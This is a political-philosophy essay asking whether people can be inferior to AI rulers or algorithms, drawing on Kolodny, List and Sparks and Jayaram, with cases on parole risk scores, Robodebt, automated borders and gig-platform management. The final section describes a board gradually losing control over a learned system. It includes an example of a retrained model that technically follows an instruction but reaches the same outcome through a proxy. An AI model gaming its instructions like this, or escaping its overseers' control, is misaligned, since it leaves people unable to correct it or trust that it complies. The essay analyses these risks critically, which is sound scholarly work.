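The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that states and firms resemble AI systems more closely than people usually notice. He thinks organised groups really are agents, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, whereas nobody needs to attribute goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group. On his view, agency can have biological, electronic or social hardware, so a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people.

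If List is right, an AI governor and Indonesia are both artificial agents, and Kolodny could say of the AI, as he does of Indonesia, that a person cannot rank below it. Giving the AI legal personhood would not change this. A 2017 report for the European Parliament proposed exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but that would make robots legal persons as corporations are, not natural persons.

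But List also distinguishes the two cases, because people constitute a group agent but usually only cause an AI system to exist. What a group thinks and does depends entirely on what its members think and do under its rules. Designers and operators can influence an AI's decisions, but nothing they think or do settles them in the same way.

List notes that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose that the valley's council has three members and will confine households only if the sickness is spreading, confinement would slow it, and there is enough food. Each councillor rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. If they vote on the conditions separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the council confines the villager even though every councillor would have voted against confining her. It would be misleading to say that she is subject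 to what any of them wanted, but she can still point to three people who had a vote when she had none.

A company can still have human superiors when no individual is clearly to blame for what it does. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have filled this gap in responsibility. Whatever their share of the blame, the company's directors had power over its ships that ordinary crew members lacked.

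An AI ruler could lack both. List names three roles that can make people responsible for what an AI does: knowingly operating it, authorising it (as an owner or regulator might), and designing it. It also makes sense to look for superiors among the people in these roles, though someone can be responsible because of something they did long ago, and a superior must have an advantage now. If the company that bought the valley leaves its decisions to an AI that the board can overrule, the board members are easy to identify as superiors.

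List thinks, however, that AI systems could run with little or no human input. Some might have no designer, because they could evolve in an artificial environment. If such a system governed the valley, and nobody owned it or could overrule it, there might be no one in any of the three roles.

He compares the makers of an AI to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison also holds for rank, up to a point. If a child grows up to be a tyrant, his subjects are inferior to him but not necessarily to his parents. The tyrant, however, is a natural person, so Kolodny can count him as their superior. The villager's search for a superior would end with an AI, which Kolodny cannot count as one because it is not a natural person.

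### What the state case supports

One reason to accept Kolodny's view of states is that it rules out few of their subjects' objections. Even if people cannot be inferior to Indonesia, they can still object to being inferior to Indonesian officials, and there may be no further inferiority to object to. Once the villager has ranked the company's directors and shareholders above her, ranking the company above her as well would seem to count the same power twice.

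If this is what makes the restriction plausible, the restriction does not extend to an autonomous AI. The AI's power would not already belong to a set of people, so counting the AI as a superior would not count anything twice. Someone who accepts the restriction for this reason would have to consider the AI separately, and might conclude that it is itself a superior. Under a state, people are still the superiors, though good institutions can make them less objectionable ones.

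If the restriction instead rests on the idea that persons and artificial agents cannot be ranked against each other, it makes no difference whether there are people behind the ruler. The subjects of an autonomous AI that treated everyone alike would have no complaint about rank. In this respect, they would be better off than the citizens of most democracies, where officials and wealthy donors have more influence than other people. Kolodny could accept this and say that anything wrong with such rule is not a matter of rank. As Pettit notes, Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable even when that power is not a superior's, though Kolodny finds inferiority more clearly objectionable.

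This second defence still needs a reason to group an AI with companies rather than with people. List offers one possible explanation. He argues that only things with at least the potential for conscious experience matter morally for their own sake, and he thinks that companies and the AI systems he considers lack that potential. On this view, a university has rights to own buildings and sign contracts only because this helps it to serve people. If companies cannot be ranked against persons because they do not matter for their own sake, then an AI without consciousness cannot be ranked against persons either. But perhaps companies cannot be ranked because they are made up of people, each of whom can be ranked, and that reason does not apply to an AI. Kolodny's examples do not show which explanation is right, because Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church and Procter and Gamble all lack consciousness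 and all consist of people.

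## Automated decisions in courts, borders and welfare offices

Officials exercise much of their power over other people through individual decisions, such as whether a prisoner goes home or a family keeps its benefits. Governments have been handing some of these decisions, or parts of them, to software. If being ruled is objectionable because it places people beneath those who rule them, this should reduce the problem, since software can remove some of those rulers from the decision.

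### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS is a commercial program that courts and prison services in the United States use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and gives risk scores from one to ten. Judges can see the scores when they sentence someone, but COMPAS does not decide the sentence.

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that sold the program treated its workings as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had arrived at his scores.

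The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but it limited how judges could use risk scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. They may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, though it seems hard to do this without also deciding who goes there. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court expected judges to use discretion and disregard a score that didn't fit the other evidence.

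These safeguards depend on judges not relying too heavily on the score. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford (2026) doubts that officials reliably avoid this. He points to automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has given an answer. He also cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues, which found that risk scores were racially discriminatory and were being used in sentencing, which their designers had not intended. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. The company behind the scores replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true if the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending.

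In Wisconsin, officials kept the final decision, and the court treated their discretion as the defendant's protection against the machine. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) argues that people need protection from official discretion itself.

### The case for taking officials out

They use "rule by automation" to mean any automated process that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. A camera that issues tickets for running red lights is a simple example. COMPAS is at most a partial example when judges use it as the Wisconsin court allows.

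Their argument starts from the rule of law, which both republicans and social egalitarians value because it makes officials follow rules rather than their own wishes. They adopt three requirements for the state from Gowder, a theorist of the rule of law. First, officials may use force only as a reasonable, good-faith reading of existing rules allows. Second, the rules must be public, and officials must explain how the rules apply and listen to arguments about them. Third, the rules must not draw distinctions that public reasons cannot justify. Meeting the first two requirements makes officials less able to set themselves above citizens, and meeting the third prevents the law from setting some citizens above others.

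However, somebody has to decide which rule fits a case, what it means and what it requires. American police officers, for instance, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague, and authorities often defer to the officer's view of whether she met it. Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if every citizen had an equal say in adopting the standard, a person whom an officer decides to search would still be at the mercy of that officer's judgement.

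As Sparks and Jayaram read him, Pettit thinks discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions and punish abuses, if they have good reason by local standards to trust the official, if citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain her, and if those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. An unwelcome decision is then just "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply that a police officer still chooses whom to search, and that trust in the police is hard to secure. They also don't think that having laws requires accepting discretion, because a machine might apply the law without it.

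So they propose replacing the official with a system that applies the rule. The system would have no will or intentions, so on Pettit's view it could not dominate anybody. It would treat like cases alike and, if it were transparent enough, people could predict its decisions. Nobody would need to flatter it. If it were badly designed, it might misinterpret a rule, but it could not do so in bad faith, because it would have no ends of its own. And since a machine cannot be anyone's social superior, they argue, no new superior would take the official's place.

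Sparks and Jayaram do not need to show that the machine would make better decisions. Some republicans defend discretion by saying that experts can fit abstract laws to concrete cases. Sparks and Jayaram answer that this may be a reason to leave people at an expert's mercy, but it does not show that they are free of it. This seems right, and it fits the case of the villager whose landlord kept her indoors for not bowing to him.

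Transparency is a bigger problem for their proposal. Loomis could not predict how COMPAS would rate him or find out afterwards why it gave him that rating. A secret system can be perfectly consistent and still leave people guessing, much as they would guess at a judge's mood.

### Law inherited from the dead

Much of Sparks and Jayaram's argument depends on the claim that a machine cannot be a superior, which they support using a distinction from Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) between positive and merely equal procedures. A positive procedure, such as a vote, gives people some influence over a decision. A merely equal procedure only has to ensure that nobody has more influence than anyone else, so a lottery qualifies because it gives nobody any influence. Sparks and Jayaram see this as an advantage of the lottery, because an interest group can capture a vote and so gain an objectionable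 kind of power over everyone else.

Sparks and Jayaram report that Kolodny writes favourably of inheriting many of our laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past", because it does not make us inferior to other people. Nobody now alive influenced a statute passed in 1850, and the legislators who passed it are not our superiors because we have no ongoing social relations with the dead. Sparks and Jayaram think that automating the enforcement and adjudication of law would bring the same benefit.

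But the dead and the machine fail to count as superiors for different reasons. The legislators of 1850 were natural persons, and they are not our superiors because we have no relationship with them. A system that decides parole deals with prisoners every week, so it comes closer than the dead to having a relationship with them. If it is nobody's superior, that is because Kolodny allows only natural persons to be superiors. The comparison with the dead therefore gives someone who doubts this restriction no independent reason to accept it.

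Nobody can lobby the dead, either, and they cannot rewrite a statute after seeing who will benefit. But living people can repeal it, and those with more influence over whether to do so have more power over everyone who lives under it. Inherited law is therefore compatible with equality only as long as nobody has more influence than anyone else over its repeal.

Living people also have to apply it. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject later generations to their will, but only where living officials treat the inherited rules as reasons for action and have the power to enforce them. Kolodny could agree and still deny that the dead outrank anybody, since being subject to someone's instructions need not involve an ongoing relationship with him. That denial would not extend to the officials who carry out the instructions. A judge who applies the statute of 1850 is alive,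 has power over the defendant, and decides what the old words mean. Automation could remove her, but the result would resemble rule by the dead only if no living person had taken over her power through the machine.

### The people who deploy the system

Müller (2023) argues in a conference abstract, *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, that some people do hold this power. She sets out the case for automation in Kolodny's terms. If the problem with political authority is subordination to other people, then replacing those people with algorithms would seem to solve it, because nobody could complain of being subordinate to an algorithm. She grants that algorithmic rule would ideally be more predictable and less discriminatory, but argues that whoever deploys the algorithm still has power over everyone else, even though the algorithm limits how they can use that power by making it depend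 on rules.

Kolodny's theory supports her, because it treats greater influence over an impersonal framework as power over the people who live within it. His principle of Supersession gives the same result.

Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the objection that automated systems are merely tools of human power. They reply that even if a system only transmits the will of the officials who installed it, it transmits a general decision those officials made beforehand, not a fresh decision about each person. They quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that when a dominant group starts to rule by public rules, its subordinates are better off in an important way, because they know where they stand, can make plans and no longer have to curry favour.

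That improves how superiors treat people but doesn't remove the superiors, just as a caste that governed by published rules would still be a caste. Sparks and Jayaram accept that many republicans would want more, so they also answer that a system need not transmit officials' will if it meets the conditions Pettit sets for laws. Representatives chosen by equal votes, or their delegates, would have to adopt it. Citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it would have to give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. They imagine a bank whose lending algorithm meets none of these conditions and encodes the bankers' interests, but a public system might meet them all.

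This is a good answer to Müller, but it depends mostly on democracy. Equal influence over the people who install a system stops those people from being superiors, and would do so even if they installed a department of clerks instead. Automation can also remove discretion that elections hardly affect, such as a police officer's on the street. How much this helps depends on whether the discretion disappears or moves elsewhere.

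### One parole decision made three ways

Suppose a prisoner who has served six years of a ten-year sentence applies for parole. The law requires the judge to release him unless he would be an unreasonable risk to the public. She reads his file, talks to him for twenty minutes and turns him down. The prisoner knows that her colleague in the next courtroom might have let him go, and he spent a week before the hearing practising how to look sorry.

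Kolodny would not object to the official's discretion as such, since judging whether a particular man is dangerous may require a lot of it. If she refuses him because he reminds her of someone she dislikes, she breaks the rule of least discretion, but nobody may be able to tell that this was her reason, perhaps not even she herself.

Suppose the legislature replaces the judge with a fixed rule. A prisoner gets one point for each earlier conviction, one for each breach of prison rules in the past two years, and two if he is under 25. Anyone with five points or fewer is released. This prisoner is 24, with three earlier convictions and one breach, so he has six points and stays in prison. He knows in advance that on his next birthday he will have four points and be released, provided he behaves. Legislators can still change the rule, but they have to do so in public and for every prisoner at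 once. Sparks and Jayaram seem to be right about this case. The judge no longer has power over the prisoner, and that power has not passed to the machine that adds up his points, since a clerk could do the same sum by hand.

Suppose instead that the parole department trains a model on the records of past parolees to estimate each prisoner's chance of reoffending within two years, and releases anyone below 30 per cent. This prisoner's estimate is 28 per cent, so he is due to go home. Then a parolee commits a notorious murder, and the director of the department lowers the cut-off to 25 per cent. If 90 of that year's 1,000 applicants score between 25 and 30 per cent, she has kept all 90 in prison with one change and without meeting any of them, which no single judge could have done in an afternoon.

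Besides setting the cut-off, the director decides whether "reoffending" means a new arrest or a new conviction. More people are arrested than convicted, so choosing arrests will push the scores up. She also decides which years' records the model learns from and when to retrain it. Müller's description fits her well, because she has power over many more people than the judge had, but the model restricts how she can use it. She can't, for example, refuse a man for failing to look sorry.

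If an official can retune the model often and in private, even favouritism can return. An official who wanted to keep a particular man in prison could give more weight to some rare feature of his record, then change it back a week later. Lovett's point about rules holds only while the rules stay fixed, and a learned model can be easier to change than a statute and harder to read.

| | Judge | Fixed points rule | Learned model that officials can retune |
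|---|---|---|---|
| Who can single out this prisoner | The judge | Nobody, while the rule stands | Officials, if they can retune it unnoticed |
| Who can change many outcomes at once | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature and the department |
| Can he predict the decision? | Only roughly | Yes | Only if officials publish the model and leave it alone |
| How he can improve his chances | Behave well and impress the judge | Behave well and turn 25 | Do whatever lowers his score, if he can find out what that is |

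The legislature could require a public vote on every change to the model, which would make it more like the points rule. If it instead banned all changes, prisoners would be living under something close to the dead hand of the past once the people who built the model had retired. Müller could still point to the legislators, who could repeal the ban but choose not to.

Equal influence over those legislators would answer her, but the prisoner doesn't have it, because nearly every American state bars people from voting while in prison for a felony. The points rule treats all prisoners alike and none of them can change it, so it makes him the equal of other prisoners, but not of the people outside who can change it.

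### Blaming an official and blaming a machine

Sparks and Jayaram have a reservation about their own conclusion because they suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They leave it to experiments to test whether people feel this way, and ask whether the unease could have a basis in freedom or equality. They look for one in role-reversibility, the idea that people who make decisions should be able to change places with those who live under them.

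In its classical form, this means that lawmakers must obey their own laws. A machine cannot do so, but judges rarely stand trial either. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson suggest that it is enough if the roles could have been reversed, as with a juror and a defendant. Sparks and Jayaram are not convinced, and imagine a society that picks its rulers at random in childhood and gives them wide discretion for life. Anyone could have been picked, but the rulers' decisions would hardly be the outcome of democracy.

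Sparks and Jayaram's own suggestion is what they call moral-evaluative role-reversibility, which means that when an official judges us, we can judge her in return, by blaming or resenting her as well as by criticising her decision. They think this matters for equality because in a caste system the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. It also gives people some influence, since officials, like everyone else, are vulnerable to other people's resentment. We can criticise a machine's decisions, but it makes little sense to resent a machine, because resentment is a response to the quality of someone's will. They compare this to a marriage that lacks something important because the spouses, despite having an equal say in everything, are indifferent to each other's blame. But they add that society isn't like a marriage, and they are unsure whether criticism without blame would be too little.

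The comparison with caste supports the claim of inferiority less than it seems to. A low-caste person is not allowed to blame his superiors because they are supposed to be above reproach. If it makes no sense for the prisoner to blame a parole model, the reason is the same as with a wolf, and it doesn't rank the model above him. At most he has lost a valuable relationship with the person who decides his case. That would be a real loss, but in Kolodny's scheme it looks more like a matter of improvement than of inferiority.

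Having no human decision-maker to blame may also be a small loss for the people who most need protection, because blame has most influence when the person blaming has little to fear. A prisoner can resent the judge who turned down his application, but he would be unwise to show it if she will hear his next one.

He could instead blame whoever designed or installed the machine. Sparks and Jayaram grant this, but observe that the further a designer is from a decision, the more easily she can say that she did not foresee it. In the 2010s, for example, the Australian government ran a welfare scheme called Robodebt, which used automated calculations to demand repayments from people who had received benefits. It spread their annual income evenly over the year, though many had earned it unevenly, and so charged them for debts they did not owe. A claimant who phoned to complain might reach someone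 who had not decided anything. It took a public inquiry to establish who was to blame. In 2023, years after the first demands went out, a royal commission severely criticised several former ministers and senior officials.

In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will". They say people could sensibly blame such a system, but they set it aside as remote from their concerns. The footnote does not mention that the exception also affects their argument that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. An AI with enough of a will to deserve blame could also dominate the people it ruled, and a republican would then have no general reason to prefer it to a judge.

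This looks less remote now, because a current AI agent that handled the prisoner's case would meet Pettit's definition of an agent. It might still be an unsuitable target for resentment, if resentment requires a target that can care about him or fail to. The prisoner could then be dominated by something he could not sensibly blame. That would be worse than the points rule in that he is dominated, and worse than the judge in that he cannot sensibly blame what dominates him. The argument about social hierarchy is less vulnerable to this problem, because Kolodny's restriction does not depend on whether a machine has a will.

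### Automated borders

Branford raises a different objection to automation, about the relationships it replaces. He asks us to imagine two domes with identical resources and opportunities, connected by a single passage. The residents of Dome A control the passage, come and go as they please, and do not let the residents of Dome B in. Nobody is poorer as a result, but he thinks the arrangement marks one group as superior to the other.

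He sees the same thing at real borders, building on Daniel Sharp's argument that wealthy states' immigration restrictions subject disadvantaged migrants to unequal power. According to 2018 figures, German authorities rejected about 22 per cent of visa applicants from Africa and about 2 per cent of those from North America and Australia. Officials apply their criteria strictly, leave applicants little room to explain their circumstances, and give vague reasons for refusals. Treating migrants as equals would require paying attention to each one's situation, but states say they don't have the staff. AI seems to offer a solution because it doesn't tire and could consider every application in detail.

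Branford wants officials to pay more attention to individuals, while Sparks and Jayaram want them to have less discretion. These aims conflict if the only way to attend to someone's circumstances is to let an official decide how much those circumstances matter. Branford thinks that even an AI that could take in the whole of an application would not satisfy both. Some of his reasons concern faults in existing systems, such as biased training data and explanations that may not give the real grounds for a decision. Others may become outdated. For example, he says that AI systems keep no persistent history that could inform their dealings with people, but AI agents can now carry memories from one task to the next.

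He also argues that an AI border would be objectionable even if it worked perfectly, because imposing it on migrants would itself be an exercise of state power over them. He concedes that this objection might not apply if the applicants had chosen the AI themselves, or if it only reviewed cases that a human had already refused.

Branford's final objection is about displacement. The border acts on behalf of the state's citizens, so migrants have a relationship with them, however indirect. The relationship is unequal, and migrants can demand that citizens put it right. In Branford's view, an AI cannot take part in this kind of relationship because it cannot recognise anybody as an equal. If citizens let it make the decisions, they can claim that migrants no longer have a relationship to complain about, much as feudal lords could if they had left decisions about their serfs' lives to the weather,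 wild animals or dice.

It matters whether the lords can take the decisions back. If they can stop using the dice whenever they like, they are still lords. The dice have only hidden the relationship, and the serfs can make Müller's complaint. If the lords have permanently given up all control over what the dice decide, the serfs are no longer at their mercy in those matters, but at the mercy of chance. The serfs may be no better off, but ending an unequal relationship, as a master does when he frees a slave, isn't wrong just because someone could have repaired it instead.

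A decision also does not have to come from something that can recognise people as equals. For decades the United States used a lottery to choose who could apply for some of its immigrant visas. A lottery cannot recognise anyone as an equal, yet losing one seems less of a slight than being refused by an officer who would have given a Canadian the benefit of the doubt. The lottery is a merely equal procedure among the applicants, but not between them and American citizens, because the citizens' government decides how many visas there are and whether to hold the lottery at all.

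Automating the border would leave that inequality in place, even on Sparks and Jayaram's terms. They defend automation only if the people who live under a system have equal influence over those who install it. A citizen who gets a ticket from a traffic camera or a letter from a benefits office can have that influence, at least in principle. A migrant has no vote in the country she is trying to enter, and she would still be subject to the people who can change the rules, even if a machine applied them faithfully.

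## Delivery and ride-hail workers managed by an algorithm

Software assigns jobs to couriers and drivers on platforms such as Deliveroo and Uber, sets their pay and can cut them off from work. Unlike citizens of a democracy, who can vote for the people who choose the government's software, these workers can't vote for the people who choose the software that manages them. Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), an article on platform work, quotes Shaf Hussain, who delivers food in London. He accepts that the companies control him, but he likes that "I've not got any human boss on me" and doubts he could work for someone again.

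If nobody can be inferior to software, Hussain may have escaped inferiority at work when an algorithm replaced his boss. Or he may still have human superiors whom he never meets.

### How the software manages people

When a customer orders a meal, the software picks a courier, offers her a fee and gives her a short time to accept. She can refuse, but according to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, workers who reject too many offers get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn. The customer can rate her afterwards, and if her ratings fall too low, the company may deactivate (close) her account.

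Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* lists powers that bosses tend to have, including giving orders, changing people's pay, firing them, reassigning them and monitoring their work. Platform software can do all of this without a supervisor. Muldoon and Raekstad's *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022) draws together earlier studies of how it does so. In one, Uber drivers saw a passenger's average rating but not the destination before accepting a trip, so they could not tell whether the trip was worth taking. Workers traded guesses about the software in WhatsApp groups. Some had lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision.

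*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers earned less, waited longer between jobs and found their pay harder to predict, while Uber kept a larger share of the fare. In the United States, *The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reported that six of the seven platforms it examined used opaque algorithms to assign jobs and set pay. Nearly half of the workers in its Texas survey whose accounts had been deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing on appeal.

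Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) observe in *Selling the self* that platforms attract workers with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship, but that many workers' lives are nothing like a flourishing entrepreneur's.

Kolodny nevertheless doubts that gig work creates new complaints about inferiority. He accepts that a platform may use its market power to lower pay, leave workers to bear the cost of quiet periods, and avoid labour law by calling them freelancers. But he regards these mainly as complaints about improvement. He doesn't think a ride-hail driver is subject to more power or authority than a taxi driver with regulated fares. Passengers can give the driver a bad rating, but the driver can also give them one.

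The comparison with taxis seems too generous to the platforms. A platform can change what it offers a particular driver from one trip to the next, whereas a regulated taxi fare is a public rule that applies to every driver. Ratings are also less equal than they look, because a driver with a bad rating may lose her income, while a passenger with one may have to take the bus. If restaurant servers can be inferior to each customer in turn, as Kolodny suggests, drivers can presumably be inferior to their passengers, though any one rating usually matters less to a driver than a tip does to a server.

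Kolodny's tempering factors count in the platforms' favour in one way, because a courier can escape the inequality more easily than workers in most jobs can, at least for an hour or a day. She can log off whenever she likes and may be able to work for a competitor the same evening. This helps less if she needs the money and the software sets decent pay only on Friday nights.

### Who dominates the courier

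Muldoon and Raekstad say that a person suffers algorithmic domination if she is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm's instructions can reach her without anyone first interpreting them or making a decision. In their view, the owners and managers dominate her, acting together as a group agent through shared beliefs and joint intentions. The definition does not say that the algorithm itself dominates her.

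They argue that the software increases three powers bosses already had, by letting them withhold more information, control more closely who does which task, and reward or punish performance more often. Human supervisors can watch only a limited number of people at once, and they sometimes bend the rules for someone having a bad day, but couriers who write to a platform often get a template reply.

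Jonne Maas, a philosopher of technology, defends a similar view in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022). She argues that people affected by a machine-learning system depend on those who develop and deploy it, because they need the system to get what they want. This dependence amounts to domination if nobody can hold the developers and deployers to account. Her account is useful when the developers and deployers are different people. If a restaurant chain rents its dispatch software from another firm, the firm can change how the software treats couriers by updating it, and the chain can choose its settings or stop using it. Maas would say both have power over the couriers. Her remedies include outside audits and designs that let people contest decisions.

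In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes Uber, search engines and social networks as algorithmic intermediaries, meaning computer systems that connect people and actively shape how they deal with one another. Uber's software determines which drivers and passengers meet, what each learns about the other and what the trip costs. So a passenger's power over a driver depends partly on how much weight the software gives to ratings. But Lazar thinks that relations with a company or a bot have so far reduced to relations with the people who steer the company, or who design or deploy the bot, so he does not treat the software as a further party to the relationship. He thinks generative AI may change this.

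All three accounts place people behind a platform's software. Muldoon and Raekstad are less sure about cases where no such person remains. They imagine a legislator who sets up a regime of automata and dies soon afterwards. They count this as algorithmic domination, but take no position on whether something that is not an agent can dominate. In the workplace, they think bosses would still dominate workers even if the software needed little or no human intervention, because bosses choose to install it and keep it in place.

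Only the second of these reasons shows that bosses have power now. A founder who installed the software, sold her shares and retired may be to blame for what it does to couriers, but she no longer has any power over them. The current managers do, provided they can change the software or stop using it.

Claims about domination may not also apply to inferiority. Since Kolodny does not allow a group agent to be the courier's superior, he has to look for superiors among the group's members, who may be as different as a founder with most of the votes, a manager who sets bonuses in one city, and a minor shareholder who has never used the app.

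As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power puts one person beneath another only if it is "subjectively registered", for instance because the weaker party submits to it. This condition makes more sense if it requires only that a courier notice the power, as she does when she accepts a badly paid order to protect her score. Muldoon and Raekstad report that workers often cannot tell whether a person or a program has made a decision about them. If a courier had to know whose power she was under, a company could raise her standing by hiding its managers better.

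### Supersession with software in the middle

The principle of Supersession, which traces subordination up a chain of control, helps identify which of these individuals count. In an example from Kolodny's book, Hyman has more influence than Loman over the decisions of an agent, Beta, which might be a committee on which Hyman sits or an office he holds. If another agent, Alpha, controls Beta, then to that extent Loman is inferior to whichever natural persons can influence Alpha, rather than to Hyman.

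Alpha has more control over Beta if its instructions leave Beta little discretion, if it can issue new ones often, and if it can quickly overturn Beta's decisions or change who influences Beta.

If the company's board takes Alpha's place, the software takes Beta's and the courier takes Loman's, there may be no one in Hyman's. Supersession normally transfers inferiority from one set of people to another, but there may be no person at the software's level to transfer it from. The board members are the courier's superiors because they can do a great deal to her through the software and she can do very little to them, which we can see without a special principle. Supersession helps show who is not her superior. If the board decides what the software does and can have it rewritten at any time, the engineer who wrote the code for closing accounts has little power of her own. A manager who can hand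 out bonuses as he pleases is more like Hyman.

So Hussain has a point about human bosses. In a traditional courier firm, a dispatcher can save the worst jobs for someone he dislikes, because the owner cannot check everything he does. Replacing him with software removes one of the courier's superiors, but it also removes someone who might have taken her side. It also gives the people at the top more power over her, because software applies a new instruction to every courier at once.

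Putting a person back into the process can create inferiority rather than remove it. A European Union directive of 2024 requires a human being to take any decision to close a platform worker's account, and it gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. This may well protect couriers from mistakes. But if the person who decides has real discretion, the courier gains a superior, as a prisoner does when a judge rather than a fixed rule decides on parole. If that person simply approves what the software recommends, the courier gains no superior but also gets little protection.

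### The same software under different owners

Who a courier's superiors are could vary a great deal depending on who owns the software that manages her, even if the software, its orders and her pay stay the same.

If one man owns the whole company, he is the courier's superior, even if he has never heard of her. He could cut the pay of thirty thousand couriers at will or have the software send the best orders to his nephew. The inequality is less objectionable if he uses the software only in the ways that efficient and fair production requires, but she has to rely on him to do so.

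If the owner sold his shares to a million people, the courier would still not be the equal of everyone above her, and the new shareholders might not even be in charge. Shareholders can vote for directors, but they rarely tell the company how to assign deliveries, and few could overturn a deactivation. By Kolodny's measures, they have some control over who runs the company and very little over what it does from day to day. Much of the courier's inferiority would then be to the executives, in the matters shareholders leave to them. Buying a share would not make her equal to the largest shareholders, because she would have one vote and an investment fund might have fifty million.

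A cooperative could make a bigger difference without changing what a courier sees on her phone. Muldoon and Raekstad describe CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives that workers own and manage. Its own software matches couriers with orders and estimates delivery times. If the workers all have an equal say, a courier may dislike the rule that sends her across town, but nobody had more influence over it than she did. If the members hired extra couriers for the summer without giving them a vote, those couriers would have less influence than every member.

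A city could also run the platform. Suppose it has 400,000 voters, 3,000 of them couriers, and the voters back a one-pound cut in the delivery fee. The cut makes the couriers poorer, and they had no realistic chance of defeating it. If the new fee is unfair to them, they have a complaint about improvement. But each courier had the same opportunity to influence the decision as each voter who backed the cut, so on Kolodny's view the couriers are not inferior to those voters. A migrant courier without a vote would be inferior on this view, because she would be subject to a public over which every citizen had more influence than she did. Muldoon and Raekstad note that platform workers are often migrants.

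Kolodny's book calls this tempering factor Downward Equalization. The same non-finality tempers inferiority in ordinary jobs where a democratic state regulates the firm, so it would also temper the courier's inferiority to the sole owner.

One could object that the owner has power over her today, whatever she can do at the next election. If he closes her account on Monday and a court restores it eighteen months later, their equality at the highest level of control comes too late to help her much. Kolodny's measures of control partly support this objection because they include how soon a higher body can overrule a decision. He also concedes that representative democracy tempers officials' power less fully than direct democracy, in which citizens can give more specific instructions more often.

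Equality at the top therefore helps only to the extent that it affects how the owner uses the software. A legislature could require every platform to publish its pay formula, give reasons for each deactivation and restore the account within two days if the reasons are bad. The owner would then have little discretionary power. If inspectors could not find out how the software set pay, however, the legislature would have the final say in law but much less control in practice. Software could also strengthen democratic control, because a program that inspectors can read may follow a new law more exactly than a thousand dispatchers would.

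### How much control the board can lose

In the cases so far, the board has known what it was doing. The managers of a learned system may be unable to predict or explain its decisions, and might one day be unable to change them. The table sets out four stages, again with the board in charge.

| What the board can do | What it can no longer do | Control over how the software treats the courier |
|---|---|---|
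| Write the rules and check the results | Nothing relevant | Nearly complete |
| Set the aims and overturn any decision | Predict particular decisions | Strong |
| Overturn decisions or replace the system | Explain decisions, or tell whether the system follows instructions | Partial |
| Switch the whole system off | Change or overturn anything while the system runs | Almost none |

Being unable to predict what the software will do makes little difference to whether the board is in charge of it. A head teacher can't predict which pupils her deputies will send home, but she is still in charge of the deputies if she can tell them what to punish and reverse their decisions. Similarly, the board may not know which accounts the software will close this week, but it can still decide whether to reopen the courier's account.

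The board's lack of understanding of the software matters more, because it affects the board's ability to give instructions. Suppose the board tells its engineers to stop the software from penalising couriers who refuse orders. The retrained model no longer uses refusals, but it sends fewer orders to couriers who take long breaks, and these are mostly the same people. The board thinks the engineers have carried out its instruction, but the couriers notice no difference.

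If the software closes 2,000 accounts a week and staff have time to examine only 500, no one controls all the closures, but a manager could still restore any one courier's account. She remains subject to his power, including his power to ignore her. The board could also replace the model with a simple rule, such as giving each order to the nearest free courier. If the board keeps a model it does not understand in order to make more money, its ignorance is partly a business decision, and it would be strange if that decision made the courier less inferior to the board.

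The explanation by human controllers fails somewhere between the third stage and the fourth. Suppose the board can only switch the system off. It learns that the software has wrongly shut out one courier, but its only remedy would also shut out the other thirty thousand and end the business. The board members are still her superiors in one respect, since they could end her work and she could not end theirs. But Supersession depends on control over *how* the software exercises its power, which they no longer have. Their power to close the platform does not explain why she earned four pounds tonight instead of six, or why she, rather than another courier, lost her account.

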